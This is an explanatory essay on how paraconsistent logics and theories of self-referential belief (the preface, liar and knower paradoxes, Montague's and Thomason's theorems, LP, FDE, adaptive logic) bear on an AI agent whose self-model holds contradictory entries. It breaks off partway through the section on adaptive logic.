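# Can an AI Agent Reason Safely with Inconsistent Beliefs About Its Own Reasoning?

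## Why is one contradiction dangerous to a logical reasoner?

In classical logic, the system that most university courses teach, a sentence and its negation together entail every sentence. Logicians call this rule explosion, and logics without it are called paraconsistent. People rarely suffer from explosion, since someone who notices that two of their beliefs conflict does not go on to believe everything. An artificial agent that draws conclusions by applying formal rules to stored sentences is more vulnerable, especially if some of those sentences are about its own reasoning.

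The problem arises even in a very simple agent that has a store of sentences, which are its beliefs, and a set of inference rules for adding new ones. Some of these sentences form a self-model, which consists of beliefs about the agent's own beliefs, proofs and reasoning. Suppose the agent is moving a company's files to new servers, and its self-model contains the entry "my planner checked this step", which the planner wrote when it finished. A monitoring routine then looks for a record of the check, finds none, and adds "my planner did not check this step". One of the entries is presumably wrong, but the agent does not know which and may not have noticed that they contradict each other.

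### From two sentences to every sentence

Let A be "my planner checked this step" and let B be any sentence at all, for instance "the old files are safe to delete". Four lines lead from the two entries to B:

1. A. (Already in the store.)
2. Not-A. (Already in the store.)
3. A or B. (From line 1, by adding "or B".)
4. B. (From lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism.)

Line 3 relies on a rule that few people dispute: if A holds, then "A or B" holds, whatever B is. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which is ordinary reasoning by elimination. The problem is using both rules on the same A. The reasoner added "A or B" to its store only because it held A. In line 4 it rules out A and concludes B, although it never had any evidence for B. Since the derivation doesn't depend on what B is about, the same four lines also yield "the old files are not safe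 to delete".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, and logicians of the Cologne School resisted it in the late fifteenth century by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became the standard view only in the late nineteenth century, when logic became mathematical.

Classical logicians accept the inference from A and not-A to any conclusion B because they count an inference as valid if there is no possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. No classical case makes A and not-A true together, so the inference meets this definition whatever B is. Critics answer that this is not recognisable as reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives an example from the philosopher Mark Colyvan. In 2008, with the Riemann hypothesis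 unproved, he pointed out that nobody had claimed this very short proof of it: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, therefore the Riemann hypothesis is true. The step is valid in classical logic, but no journal would publish it as a proof.

An engineer cannot fix the agent just by deleting the explosion rule, because the agent can derive it again from the rules used in lines 3 and 4. The engineer must also remove another rule, usually disjunctive syllogism. That is a real loss, because much of what planners and diagnostic systems do is reasoning by elimination.

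### An agent that can prove everything

In logic, a theory is the set of all sentences that follow from some starting set of sentences. A theory is inconsistent if it contains some sentence and its negation, and trivial if it contains every sentence of its language. Triviality is worse, because a trivial theory contains every answer to every question and so carries no information, whereas an inconsistent theory that isn't trivial may still be informative about everything outside the contradiction.

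Suppose the file-moving agent follows the policy "carry out an action once you have proved that it is safe". With a trivial theory, it can prove that deleting the old files is safe, that keeping them is safe, and that both are unsafe. Its next action depends on which proof its search reaches first. Adding a prohibition does not help, because the agent can also prove that the prohibition has an exception, or that it has already complied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human example, adapted from Alan Weir, in which a leader who believes that war is always wrong finds that her country must go to war, and reasons that she may as well bomb civilians.

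Real theorem provers do not write out every consequence of what they store, so an agent could run for a long time without using the contradiction. But many provers work by refutation, which means they answer a query by adding its negation to the store and searching for a contradiction. If the store already contains one, the search can succeed without using the query. Every step of the resulting proof is classically valid, so a proof checker that inspects each step would pass it, and the failure would look like an ordinary, well-supported answer.

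### Errors and conflicting evidence

The most ordinary source of contradiction is undetected error. Nuel Belnap, one of the founders of relevant logic, described a computer that stores a large body of information and draws inferences from it. Such a computer will commonly hold inconsistent information, because operators make mistakes at data entry or because the data come from several places. Some contradictions may be missed when the data are cleaned, because there is no general algorithm for detecting logical falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to use a paraconsistent logic, which keeps hidden contradictions from producing spurious answers to queries. An agent probably needs both to remove the contradictions it finds and to tolerate the ones it misses.

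Contradictions can also arise without an identifiable mistake, when good evidence supports each of several claims that cannot all be true. The standard example is the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson presented in 1965. It draws on Raymond Wilder's preface to his 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, in which he apologised for the errors the book must contain. Wilder had good grounds for each assertion in the book, A₁ to Aₙ, and so believed each of them. He also had good grounds for thinking that no book of that size is free of error, and so believed not-(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ). These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable, and it is hard to say which he should have dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* adds that the 1982 reprint carried three pages of errata.

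An agent would quickly get into Wilder's position. If it stores 300 independent conclusions, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An agent that believes whatever is at least 95 percent likely will therefore believe each of the 300 conclusions and also believe that at least one of them is false.

Henry Kyburg, who had raised a similar problem about lotteries in 1961, blamed agglomeration, the principle that if it is rational to believe p and rational to believe q, it is rational to believe "p and q". Without it, a reasoner can hold jointly inconsistent beliefs and never arrive at a single belief of the form "p and not-p". But giving it up is a serious problem for an agent that relies on proof, because detachment (the inference from A and "if A then B" to B) and disjunctive syllogism also combine separate beliefs. Makinson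 (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, argued that conjunction is unreliable in such settings but can be partly salvaged as a "lossy" rule. He also held that an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational, so the useful question is when a reasoner may reasonably keep one. Some philosophers disagree and argue that, on the right theory of belief, preface writers' beliefs are consistent.

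One version of the paradox is closer to an agent checking its own proofs. A logic student has to pick a hundred truths from a list that contains only tautologies and contradictions. She believes each of her answers and, being modest, also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, it is a contradiction, and she believes it. If none is wrong, her modest belief is the negation of a conjunction of tautologies, which is itself a contradiction. Her sensible opinion about her own fallibility therefore leads her to believe a contradiction either way.

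### Self-reference

With errors and conflicting evidence one can at least hope that more information would settle the matter. Self-reference offers no such hope. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The other ingredient is the T-schema, the principle that "A" is true if and only if A: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. It looks too obvious to be worth stating. Yet the derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) needs very little else:

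1. Either L is true or L is not true. (The law of excluded middle, "A or not A".)
2. Suppose L is true. By the T-schema, L holds. But L is the sentence "L is not true", so L is not true. On this supposition L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is exactly L, so L holds, and by the T-schema L is true. Again L is both.
4. Either way, L is true and not true.

Explosion then delivers every other sentence.

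Banning sentences that refer to themselves is a poor safeguard, because most of them are harmless ("this sentence contains four words" is just false) and the harmful ones need not look unusual. Charles Parsons gave the case of someone who writes "the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that he is in room 101. An agent could make the same mistake by writing "the entry on line 40 is not true" on line 40 of its log. Checking the wording alone would not catch it. Two entries can also form a loop, if one module reports that the other's claim is true and the other reports that the first module's claim is not true.

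Removing words like "this" from the language wouldn't help either, because any theory with enough arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by giving each formula a code number. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that for every property the language can express, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that it has that property. Roughly, you build such a sentence by starting with a formula that has a blank for a number, such as "the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula __ with that formula's own code is not true", and filling the blank with the formula's own code. The result is a claim about the sentence you get by filling that formula's blank with its own code, which is the sentence you just built.

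Alfred Tarski used this construction to show that any theory that extends ordinary first-order arithmetic and contains the T-schema for all its sentences is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a short proof. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ is not true". The T-schema makes λ equivalent to "λ is true". So "λ is true" is equivalent to "λ is not true". An agent that can do arithmetic and reason about its own formulas has what the lemma requires. If it also has an unrestricted notion of truth, its reasoning contains a contradiction even without bad data. Belief and provability raise related problems.

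### Contradictory content and contradictory states

"The agent has contradictory beliefs" can mean two quite different things. Write Bel(p) for "the agent believes p". In the first case the agent stores both p and not-p:

Bel(p) and Bel(not-p).

This is contradictory content. An outside observer can describe it without any contradiction: one entry is at one address in memory, its negation is at another, and both facts are perfectly ordinary. In the second case the agent both has and lacks the same belief:

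Bel(p) and not-Bel(p).

This is a contradictory state. Here the observer's own description is a contradiction, whatever p may be about.

The file-moving agent has contradictory content. It would still have only that if its self-model held both "I believe p" and "I do not believe p". Together, those sentences describe a contradictory state, but storing them does not put the agent in one, because a self-model can be mistaken about the agent it models.

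Aristotle held that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be, because contrary opinions would be contrary properties of one mind, and nothing has contrary properties at once. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, follows Jan Łukasiewicz in rejecting this argument. Contradiction is a relation between propositions, and it does not automatically hold between the mental states that have those propositions as contents. Believing not-p is also more than failing to believe p, since someone with no opinion on p does not believe not-p. Nor does believing not-p entail not believing p, so Bel(not-p) does not entail not-Bel(p). It is easy to confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records commentators on a paradox about knowledge who moved the negation sign from inside "it is known that" to outside it, which produced a different paradox.

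Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, offers a serious defence of contradictory states. He argues that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should allow it to fail in the same way for statements about what an agent believes. His reasons are that, other things equal, we should prefer descriptions of an agent that make it more rational, and that in some cases a non-classical description makes it most rational. How well this fits an artificial agent depends on what its beliefs are. If a belief is an entry in a store, then whether the entry is there looks like a yes-or-no matter, and Caie concedes that his proposal may be incompatible with theories that assign each belief a separate inner state. He finds no such conflict if belief consists in how the agent's state as a whole divides up the possibilities.

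### Tolerating a contradiction without believing it is true

There are two well-known ways to stop the liar derivation from proving every sentence. One is to treat L as a gap, a sentence that is neither true nor false, and reject line 1. A logic in which "A or not A" can fail is called paracomplete. The other is to treat L as a glut, a sentence that is both true and false, and accept line 4 but reject the step from there to everything else. This requires a paraconsistent logic, one in which explosion fails. Some logics allow both gaps and gluts.

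Paraconsistency is a property of an inference relation, so a reasoner can use a paraconsistent logic without accepting dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Critics of paraconsistent logic have often treated the two as the same. To show that an inference is invalid, a logician needs a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. Classical logicians accept only consistent cases, but a paraconsistent logician can also count bodies of information, which may be inconsistent. The file-moving agent's store, for example, contains "my planner checked this step" and its negation, but nothing in it supports "the old files are safe to delete". The store is therefore a counterexample to explosion as a rule for drawing conclusions from it, even though in the world the planner either checked the step or did not. Many paraconsistent logics even keep "not both A and not-A"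 as a logical law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) describes a scale of four commitments from Jc Beall and Greg Restall. The mildest is only that explosion is not a valid rule. The second is that some inconsistent theories are interesting or important without being trivial. The third is that some such theories could be true, and the fourth, dialetheism, is that some are true. Most paraconsistent logicians hold the milder commitments. Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues, for instance, read the contradictions in their logic as conflicts in evidence and deny that any contradiction is true.

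Dialetheists do nearly always adopt a paraconsistent logic, because if they kept explosion they would have to accept every sentence. Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, has also argued for a slippery slope from the mildest form of paraconsistency to the strongest, dialetheism. Once it makes sense to reason from inconsistent information, he asks, what stops that information from being true? That is a reasonable question, but it has to be answered case by case. The liar paradox at least provides an apparently sound argument for a contradiction, and dialetheism draws most of its support from it. There is no comparable argument about the planner, and a dialetheist can agree with everyone else that one of the two log entries is a mistake.

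## Why would a careful agent contradict itself about its own beliefs?

Better records would fix the file-moving agent's problem. But an agent with perfect data and flawless logic can still go wrong if it can form a belief whose truth depends on whether the agent holds it. One example is the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true". If you believe that it is true, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. So if you can tell whether you believe it, you seem to end up either believing something you can see is false or not believing something you can see is true.

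### Agent Alpha

Caie turns this puzzle into an argument about an idealised reasoner, Agent Alpha. Let β be the sentence "Alpha does not believe that β is true". Alpha knows the relevant instance of the T-schema: β is true if and only if Alpha does not believe that β is true. Alpha also has perfect access to whether it believes that β is true. If it does, it believes that it does, if it doesn't, it believes that it doesn't, and it is never wrong about either. Caie grants that real people introspect less well, but he sees nothing impossible in an agent with such access.

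He then states three norms of rational belief:

- Consistency: an agent that believes a claim must not also believe its negation.
- Evidence: if an agent's evidence makes a claim certain, the agent must believe it.
- Possibility: an agent that has been rational so far must always have some way to go on being rational.

Suppose Alpha does not believe that β is true. Then it believes, infallibly, that it lacks this belief. It also knows that β is true if it does not believe that β is true. Its evidence therefore makes β certain, so by Evidence it ought to believe that β is true, but it doesn't.

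Suppose instead that Alpha does believe that β is true. Then it knows that it believes this, and knows that in this case β is not true. By Evidence, it ought to believe that β is not true. By Consistency, it then ought not to believe that β is true, but it does believe this.

In classical logic, Alpha either has the belief or lacks it. Either way it breaks a norm despite having made no earlier mistake, which contradicts Possibility. The three norms are therefore jointly inconsistent, even if Alpha believes no contradiction, and Alpha cannot meet a specification that includes all three.

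### The same problem with degrees of belief

Caie's second version addresses the suggestion that Alpha should be less sure of itself. It replaces belief with credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly Alpha believes something. Let β′ be the sentence "Alpha's credence that β′ is true is not above 0.9", and suppose Alpha is certain of exactly what its credence is. Caie needs two norms from probability theory. The first is that if one claim validly implies another, Alpha must give the second at least as much credence, so equivalent claims get equal credence. The second is that Alpha's credence in a claim's negation must be 1 minus its credence in the claim.

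The claim β′ is equivalent to "Alpha's credence in β′ is not above 0.9", so Alpha should give both claims the same credence. Suppose Alpha's credence in β′ is 0.95, and Alpha is certain of this. It must then give the second claim a credence of 0, when it should be 0.95. If its credence in β′ is instead 0.5, it must give the second claim a credence of 1, when it should be 0.5. No other number works, because a credence above 0.9 would have to equal 0, and one of 0.9 or less would have to equal 1.

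Breaking these norms can cost money. With a credence of 0.95 in β′, Alpha would pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if β′ is true. With a credence of 0 in the equivalent claim, it would also agree, for nothing, to pay a dollar if that claim is true. If both claims are true, the two payouts cancel, and if both are false, neither is made, so Alpha loses 95 cents either way. Caie thinks such sure losses are at least some evidence that the beliefs themselves are faulty.

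The paradox disappears if Alpha's self-knowledge is slightly imprecise. Suppose Alpha's credence is x, but Alpha is certain only that it lies within 0.05 of x and treats every value in that range as equally likely. For x between 0.85 and 0.95, Alpha's credence that x is above 0.9 is then 10(x − 0.85). The norms require x = 1 − 10(x − 0.85), so 11x = 9.5 and x is about 0.86. At that value Alpha satisfies both norms. Some such value exists whenever Alpha's opinion about its credence changes continuously with the credence itself. With perfect access, this opinion jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.9, and no value satisfies both norms.

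Caie does not accept this solution because it requires a principled reason to think that perfect access is impossible or irrational, and he cannot find one. That seems right as a point about rationality. But a designer can leave perfect access out without proving that it is impossible.

### The knower paradox

For knowledge, the result is a contradiction, not just a clash of norms. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the argument in 1960. Let κ be the sentence "Alpha does not know that κ is true".

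1. Suppose that Alpha knows that κ is true.
2. Then κ is true, because nobody can know a falsehood.
3. But κ is the sentence "Alpha does not know that κ is true", so Alpha does not know it. This contradicts line 1.
4. So Alpha does not know that κ is true.
5. That is κ itself, so κ is true.
6. Alpha can follow lines 1 to 5, and so comes to know that κ is true.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

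Line 2 uses factivity, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Line 6 uses the principle that an agent who knowingly deduces something by a valid method knows it. Less obviously, line 6 also requires Alpha to know that factivity holds for its own knowledge, since otherwise Alpha could not take the step in line 2 itself. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) identifies this as the assumption the paradox depends on, and proves that weakening it restores consistency without changing factivity itself.

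If we keep classical logic, Caie would rather give up the principle about deduction than factivity. Oddly, Alpha then cannot know that κ is true, but anyone else can learn it by following lines 1 to 5, even Omega, an exact duplicate of Alpha with the same evidence.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen's idea of a blindspot, a consistent claim that a particular person cannot rationally accept, makes this a little less strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not believe that polar bears have black skin. Other people can rationally believe both that the bears have black skin and that this person doesn't believe it, but the person cannot. So even ideal reasoners with the same evidence can differ in what they are able to accept.

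### Montague's and Thomason's theorems

Both arguments so far were informal, but logicians can make them formal, which shows that they don't depend on a quirk of English. To do this, they treat knowledge as a predicate that applies to a sentence's name or code number. K⟨A⟩ means "the agent knows the sentence A". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence".

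Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the two classic results. Kaplan and Montague's theorem of 1960 is that a theory extending Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent if it contains the following for all sentences A and B:

- If K⟨A⟩, then A.
- K⟨if K⟨A⟩, then A⟩.
- If arithmetic proves "if A then B" and K⟨A⟩, then K⟨B⟩.

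Montague's 1963 theorem keeps factivity, the first item, and replaces the other two with a single rule that lets the theory conclude K⟨A⟩ once it has proved A. Lines 1 to 5 above then prove κ, so the rule gives K⟨κ⟩, which contradicts line 4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Montague's theorem as a generalisation of Tarski's. A truth predicate that obeys the T-schema would satisfy all of Montague's assumptions, but those assumptions are weaker because they do not imply that the agent knows every truth. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out that the argument only needs the agent to know the conclusion of one particular, explicitly given proof. The argument therefore does not depend on the agent knowing everything it could deduce, which is plainly false of people.

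Belief might look safer, since beliefs can be false and factivity does not apply to them. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that it is not much safer. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, lists the conditions for an agent that believes a suitable theory of arithmetic:

1. If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
2. It believes every sentence of the form "if I believe A, then A".
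3. It believes every logically valid sentence.
4. If it believes A and believes "if A then B", it believes B.

An agent that meets all four conditions believes every sentence. Let μ be a sentence that is equivalent to "I do not believe μ". By condition 2, the agent believes "if I believe μ, then μ". It also believes "if μ, then I do not believe μ". Together these give "if I believe μ, then I do not believe μ", so the agent concludes "I do not believe μ". That is equivalent to μ, so it believes μ too. By condition 1, it then believes "I believe μ". It now believes both "I believe μ" and "I do not believe μ", so by explosion it believes every sentence.

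A paraconsistent logic could stop the last step, but the agent would still have the contradictory pair. Condition 2 is the agent's trust in its own beliefs, and Alexander (2012) stresses in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* that this trust leads to the contradiction whether or not the beliefs are true. Making the agent less ideal does not help much either. In *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief*, Cross (2001) proved a similar result without assuming condition 4 or any other idealisation of belief.

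### Can different norms rescue Alpha?

To keep classical logic in Alpha's case, we must give up something else, and Evidence is the obvious candidate. Alpha has evidence for β only as long as it does not believe β. We could therefore require belief only when the evidence would still make the claim certain on the supposition that the agent believed it. On that supposition, Alpha's evidence makes β certainly false, so the revised norm does not require Alpha to believe β. The philosopher Earl Conee defended a reply of this kind, on which an agent in such a position may suspend judgement even though it knows premises that obviously entail an answer.

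Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* sets out Sorensen's objection that this asks too little of a rational agent. Sorensen preferred that the agent refuse to believe it is in such a position, however strong the empirical evidence. That works better when the evidence is a doctor's report or a brain scan than for Alpha, who can derive the connection between β and its own belief from the T-schema. Raleigh gives another case that needs no empirical evidence, the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where the mental state includes that very thought.

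Caie answers both replies. Let (\*) be the sentence "Alpha does not believe the proposition expressed by (\*)", where a proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a believer believes. Suppose that Alpha does not believe this proposition. Then, by perfect access, it believes that it does not. But that belief is belief in the proposition, which contradicts the supposition, so Alpha must believe the proposition. By perfect access again, it also believes that it believes the proposition, and these two beliefs contradict each other. Consistency and Possibility therefore conflict by themselves. The argument doesn't use Evidence or assume that Alpha accepts any claim about how (\*) is connected to its beliefs.

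Caie answers the objection that (\*) doesn't express a proposition by arguing that people can clearly believe what similar self-referring sentences express. Suppose the only sentence on the board in room 301 is "what the sentence on the board in room 301 expresses is not true". John, who wrongly thinks the board reads "2 + 2 = 5", can believe exactly what the sentence expresses.

I think a more serious worry is that the new argument builds perfect access into Alpha instead of deriving it from a norm. If an agent is designed so that it must form contradictory beliefs, we may learn more from its failure about the design than about rationality.

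Another option is to give up Possibility and accept that a rational agent can be bound to fail. In a similar case from decision theory, Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities and expects Death to have predicted his choice. Whichever city he picks, he then has reason to wish he had picked the other. Caie finds this hard to accept for belief, because it is fair to criticise an agent for what it believes only if some alternative would have escaped criticism. Giving up Possibility is also little help to an engineer, who still has to decide what the agent should do with β.

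Giving up Consistency would be closest in spirit to a paraconsistent approach, but the preface paradox gives no reason to believe both p and not-p, since evidence that raises the probability of one lowers that of the other. Any defence of believing both has to come from the self-referential cases, and Caie argues that those who already reject classical logic to deal with the liar paradox have other ways to treat Alpha.

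### Can a restricted language prevent the problem?

Designers could also keep the norms and make sentences like β impossible to write. Following Tarski, they could divide the agent's language into levels, with beliefs about the world at the bottom, beliefs about those beliefs above them, and so on. A belief predicate would apply only to sentences from lower levels, so no sentence could be about whether the agent believes that same sentence.

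This also bans harmless sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Saul Kripke in which Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, while Jones asserts that most of what Nixon says about it is false. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible, even though the two are paradoxical together only in special circumstances. Two software modules that assess each other's reports would have the same problem. A less drastic option is to let the agent write any sentence but apply the principles of knowledge only to a safe class. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that this is consistent for a class they called regular sentences, and later work extended the class.

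Another restriction is to use modal logic, which treats "the agent believes that" as an operator attached directly to a sentence, like "not", rather than as a predicate of the sentence's name. Propositional modal logic has nothing like the diagonal lemma, so the agent cannot construct β. It can still construct G. E. Moore's sentence "p, and I do not believe that p". According to *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), this sentence is impossible to believe only for an agent whose beliefs are consistent and who, whenever it believes something, also believes that it believes it. Such an agent can decline to believe Moore's sentence, but declining to believe β doesn't help Alpha, because β is true if Alpha doesn't believe it.

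Perlis argues that modal logic is safe because of what it cannot express. A reasoner should be able to represent the thought "some of my beliefs are false", which requires a variable that ranges over its beliefs. It should also be able to describe what happens when one expression replaces another in a sentence. Perlis argues that a modal logic with powers of substitution and self-reference comparable to those of the predicate approach is no safer from inconsistency. So designers have to choose between a safe language and one in which the agent can fully discuss its own beliefs.

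Gorbow has found a classical compromise that needs no levels. His theory has separate predicates for knowledge and truth, and expresses factivity as "every sentence the agent knows is true". It keeps Montague's rule and deductively closed knowledge, and Gorbow proves that it is consistent. It gives up the unrestricted T-schema. The theory proves A exactly when it proves "A is true", but under a supposition, one doesn't always follow from the other. In the knower argument, one can suppose that the agent knows κ and conclude that κ is true, but cannot then infer κ itself. This is probably the strongest classical reply for an agent that must reason about its own knowledge, if the agent can do without the full T-schema.

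### How closely does a real program fit these assumptions?

A program can easily meet the self-reference requirement. It can read its own source code, and building a diagonal sentence takes little more than replacing one string with another.

Perfect access is harder to achieve, and how hard depends on what counts as a belief. If the program believes whatever it can derive, it would have to know which sentences it will never derive, and no general algorithm can determine that for a sufficiently powerful system. If it believes only what is in its store, it can check for β with one lookup. Alpha needs only this check, because Caie assumes perfect access only for β.

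But the lookup takes time, and recording its result changes the store. Perlis gives the example of an agent that has exactly two beliefs, notices this, and adds the belief "I have exactly two beliefs". It now has three, so the new belief is false. He suspects that many of the paradoxes come from treating a process with several stages as one timeless set of beliefs.

Suppose a program checks whether it has stored β, does not find it, concludes that β is true and stores it. At the next check it finds β, concludes that β is false and deletes it. The program may repeat this cycle forever, which is a fault, but it need never store β and its negation together. Caie's norms apply to an agent's beliefs at a single moment, so they do not cover a program whose conclusions are always one step out of date.

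Thomason's conditions are easier to meet by accident. A program that logs its conclusions already comes close to meeting condition 1, and a designer might well add condition 2, in the form "whatever I have concluded is true", so that the program can build on its earlier work. If the program also had enough arithmetic and ordinary logic, it could then derive every statement. Löb's theorem sets a related limit on how far a system can trust its own proofs.

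Alexander shows how a designer can avoid this. He divides a theory's assumptions into those that the agent itself accepts and those that are merely true of it. A designer may conclude from a proof of A that the agent knows A only if the agent accepts every assumption in the proof. Alexander treats "Whatever the agent knows is true" as merely true of the agent, which blocks the contradiction. With this restriction, he uses a theorem of Stephen Kleene's that lets a program refer to its own code to construct a truthful machine that knows its own code. The machine does not know that it is truthful, and Alexander argues that under the usual principles of knowledge no truthful machine can know both its own code and that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had earlier constructed a machine that knows that it is truthful, but it knows only that it has some code, not which. Alexander thinks that his own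 machine could still be useful, because the people who rely on it can know that it is truthful even though the machine cannot.

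## How do paraconsistent logics stop a contradiction from spreading?

Alexander's restrictions keep a machine from contradicting itself about its own truthfulness, but they don't help an agent whose log already contains "my planner checked this step" and its negation. That agent needs inference rules that still work when some premises conflict. The simplest paraconsistent logics get such rules by adding a truth value.

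### LP and FDE

The Logic of Paradox, or LP, has three truth values: t (true only), f (false only) and b (both true and false). Florencio Asenjo proposed the approach in his 1954 doctoral thesis, and Graham Priest developed it under its present name in 1979. Negation swaps t and f and leaves b unchanged. If we rank the values f, b, t from lowest to highest, "A and B" takes the lower of its parts' values and "A or B" takes the higher. The last column below shows the material conditional, classical logic's "if A then B", which abbreviates "not-A or B".

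| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | not-A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

The values t and b are designated, meaning that a sentence with either value can be asserted. An inference is valid if its conclusion has a designated value under every assignment in which all its premises do.

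Explosion fails on the sixth row, where A is b and B is f. For example, A could be "my planner checked this step" and B could be "the old files are safe to delete". A and not-A both have the value b, so both premises are designated, but B is not. Disjunctive syllogism fails on the same row because "A or B" and not-A are both b while B is f. Detachment for the material conditional also fails there, because A and "not-A or B" are both b while B is f. The step from A to "A or B" is still valid, but the agent can no longer use not-A to get from "A or B" to B.

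This is a serious drawback, because it limits the agent even when its beliefs are consistent. Suppose the agent believes "A or B" and "not-A" and has no evidence for A. LP still doesn't let it conclude B, because validity depends on every assignment, including the one on which A is a glut. *An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC* (Qiao and Roos, 2014) points out that LP therefore yields fewer conclusions than classical logic even from consistent knowledge.

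The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading in which the values express a reasoner's commitments, and this suits a self-model. On this reading, b means that the agent's information supports both a sentence and its negation.

First Degree Entailment, or FDE, adds a fourth value, n, for sentences with no support either way:

| Value of A | Support for A | Support for not-A | Value of not-A |
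|---|---|---|---|
| t | yes | no | f |
| f | no | yes | t |
| b | yes | yes | b |
| n | no | no | n |

In FDE, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false. These rules determine the value of every combination, sometimes with surprising results. If A is b (both true and false) and B is n (neither), then "A and B" is f, because A is false and B is not true. "A or B" is t, because A is true and B is not false.

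The designated values are again t and b, so the sixth row of the LP table is a counterexample in FDE too. Excluded middle also fails in FDE, because "A or not-A" has the value n whenever A does. Removing n from FDE gives LP, and removing b gives K3 (strong Kleene logic), which has gaps but no gluts.

Detachment is easier to repair than disjunctive syllogism. Middelburg (2011), in *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics*, describes a version of LP with a new conditional, "if A then B", which is t when A is f and otherwise has the value of B. If A and this conditional are both designated, B must be too, so detachment is valid. But the agent cannot infer not-A from the conditional and not-B. If A is t and B is b, both premises are designated but not-A is f.

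Middelburg reports a proof that no propositional logic strictly stronger than this one, in the same language, is paraconsistent. To recover more classical inferences while keeping the logic paraconsistent, a designer therefore has to add new vocabulary or rules that apply only in some circumstances.

### Marking a sentence as consistent

The first option is to add an operator ∘ to the language, where ∘A means "A is consistent". Newton da Costa began this line of work in Brazil, and logicians call the resulting systems logics of formal inconsistency. In these logics, A and not-A do not together entail everything, but A, not-A and ∘A do, so explosion still applies to sentences the agent has marked as consistent.

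This is enough to restore reasoning by elimination. Suppose the agent has "A or B", not-A and ∘A. If A holds, then A, not-A and ∘A together entail B. The other case is B itself, so B follows either way. The agent can recover any classical inference in the same way, by adding enough consistency assumptions to its premises.

It is hard to know when to add them. The absence of not-A from the store doesn't establish ∘A, because the negation might be added later or might already follow from other entries. If the file-moving agent had mistakenly marked "my planner checked this step" as consistent, the monitoring routine's conflicting report would have made the agent's theory trivial, as in classical logic. A cautious designer would therefore use the operator sparingly. In a language with self-reference, the operator can also produce paradoxes of its own.

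### Adaptive logic

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Ghent, treat every sentence as consistent until the premises show otherwise, so no one has to certify it first. Batens (2020), in *Devising the Set of Abnormalities for a Given Defeasible Rule*, defines such a logic by three components. The lower limit logic, which can be LP here, contains the rules that always hold. The abnormalities are formulas that the reasoner presumes false, here contradictions of the form "A and not-A". The strategy determines what happens when that presumption fails.

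In a proof, each line carries a condition, which lists the sentences whose consistency the line takes for granted. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* works through an example with the premises p, "not-p or r", "not-r or s", not-s, and "s or t". With conditions written out, it looks like this:

| Line | Sentence | Obtained from | Assumed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | premise | nothing |
| 2 | not-p or r | premise | nothing |
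| 3 | not-r or s | premise | nothing |
| 4 | not-s | premise | nothing |
| 5 | s or t | premise | nothing |
| 6 | t | 4, 5 | s |
| 7 | r | 1, 2 | p |
| 8 | s | 3, 7 | p, r |
| 9 | p, r or s is contradictory | 1–4 | nothing |

At line 6 the reasoner uses disjunctive syllogism to conclude t. It applies the rule twice more and derives s at line 8, which contradicts not-s at line 4. The reasoner had assumed at line 6 that s was consistent, so it withdraws t.

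However, s may not be the source of the conflict. Line 8 depends on assumptions about p and r, and one of those may be false instead. Only line 9, that at least one of p, r and s is contradictory, follows without assumptions. Under the strategy Batens calls Reliability, the reasoner then withdraws every line that relies on the consistency of any of the three, and so withdraws r and s along with t.

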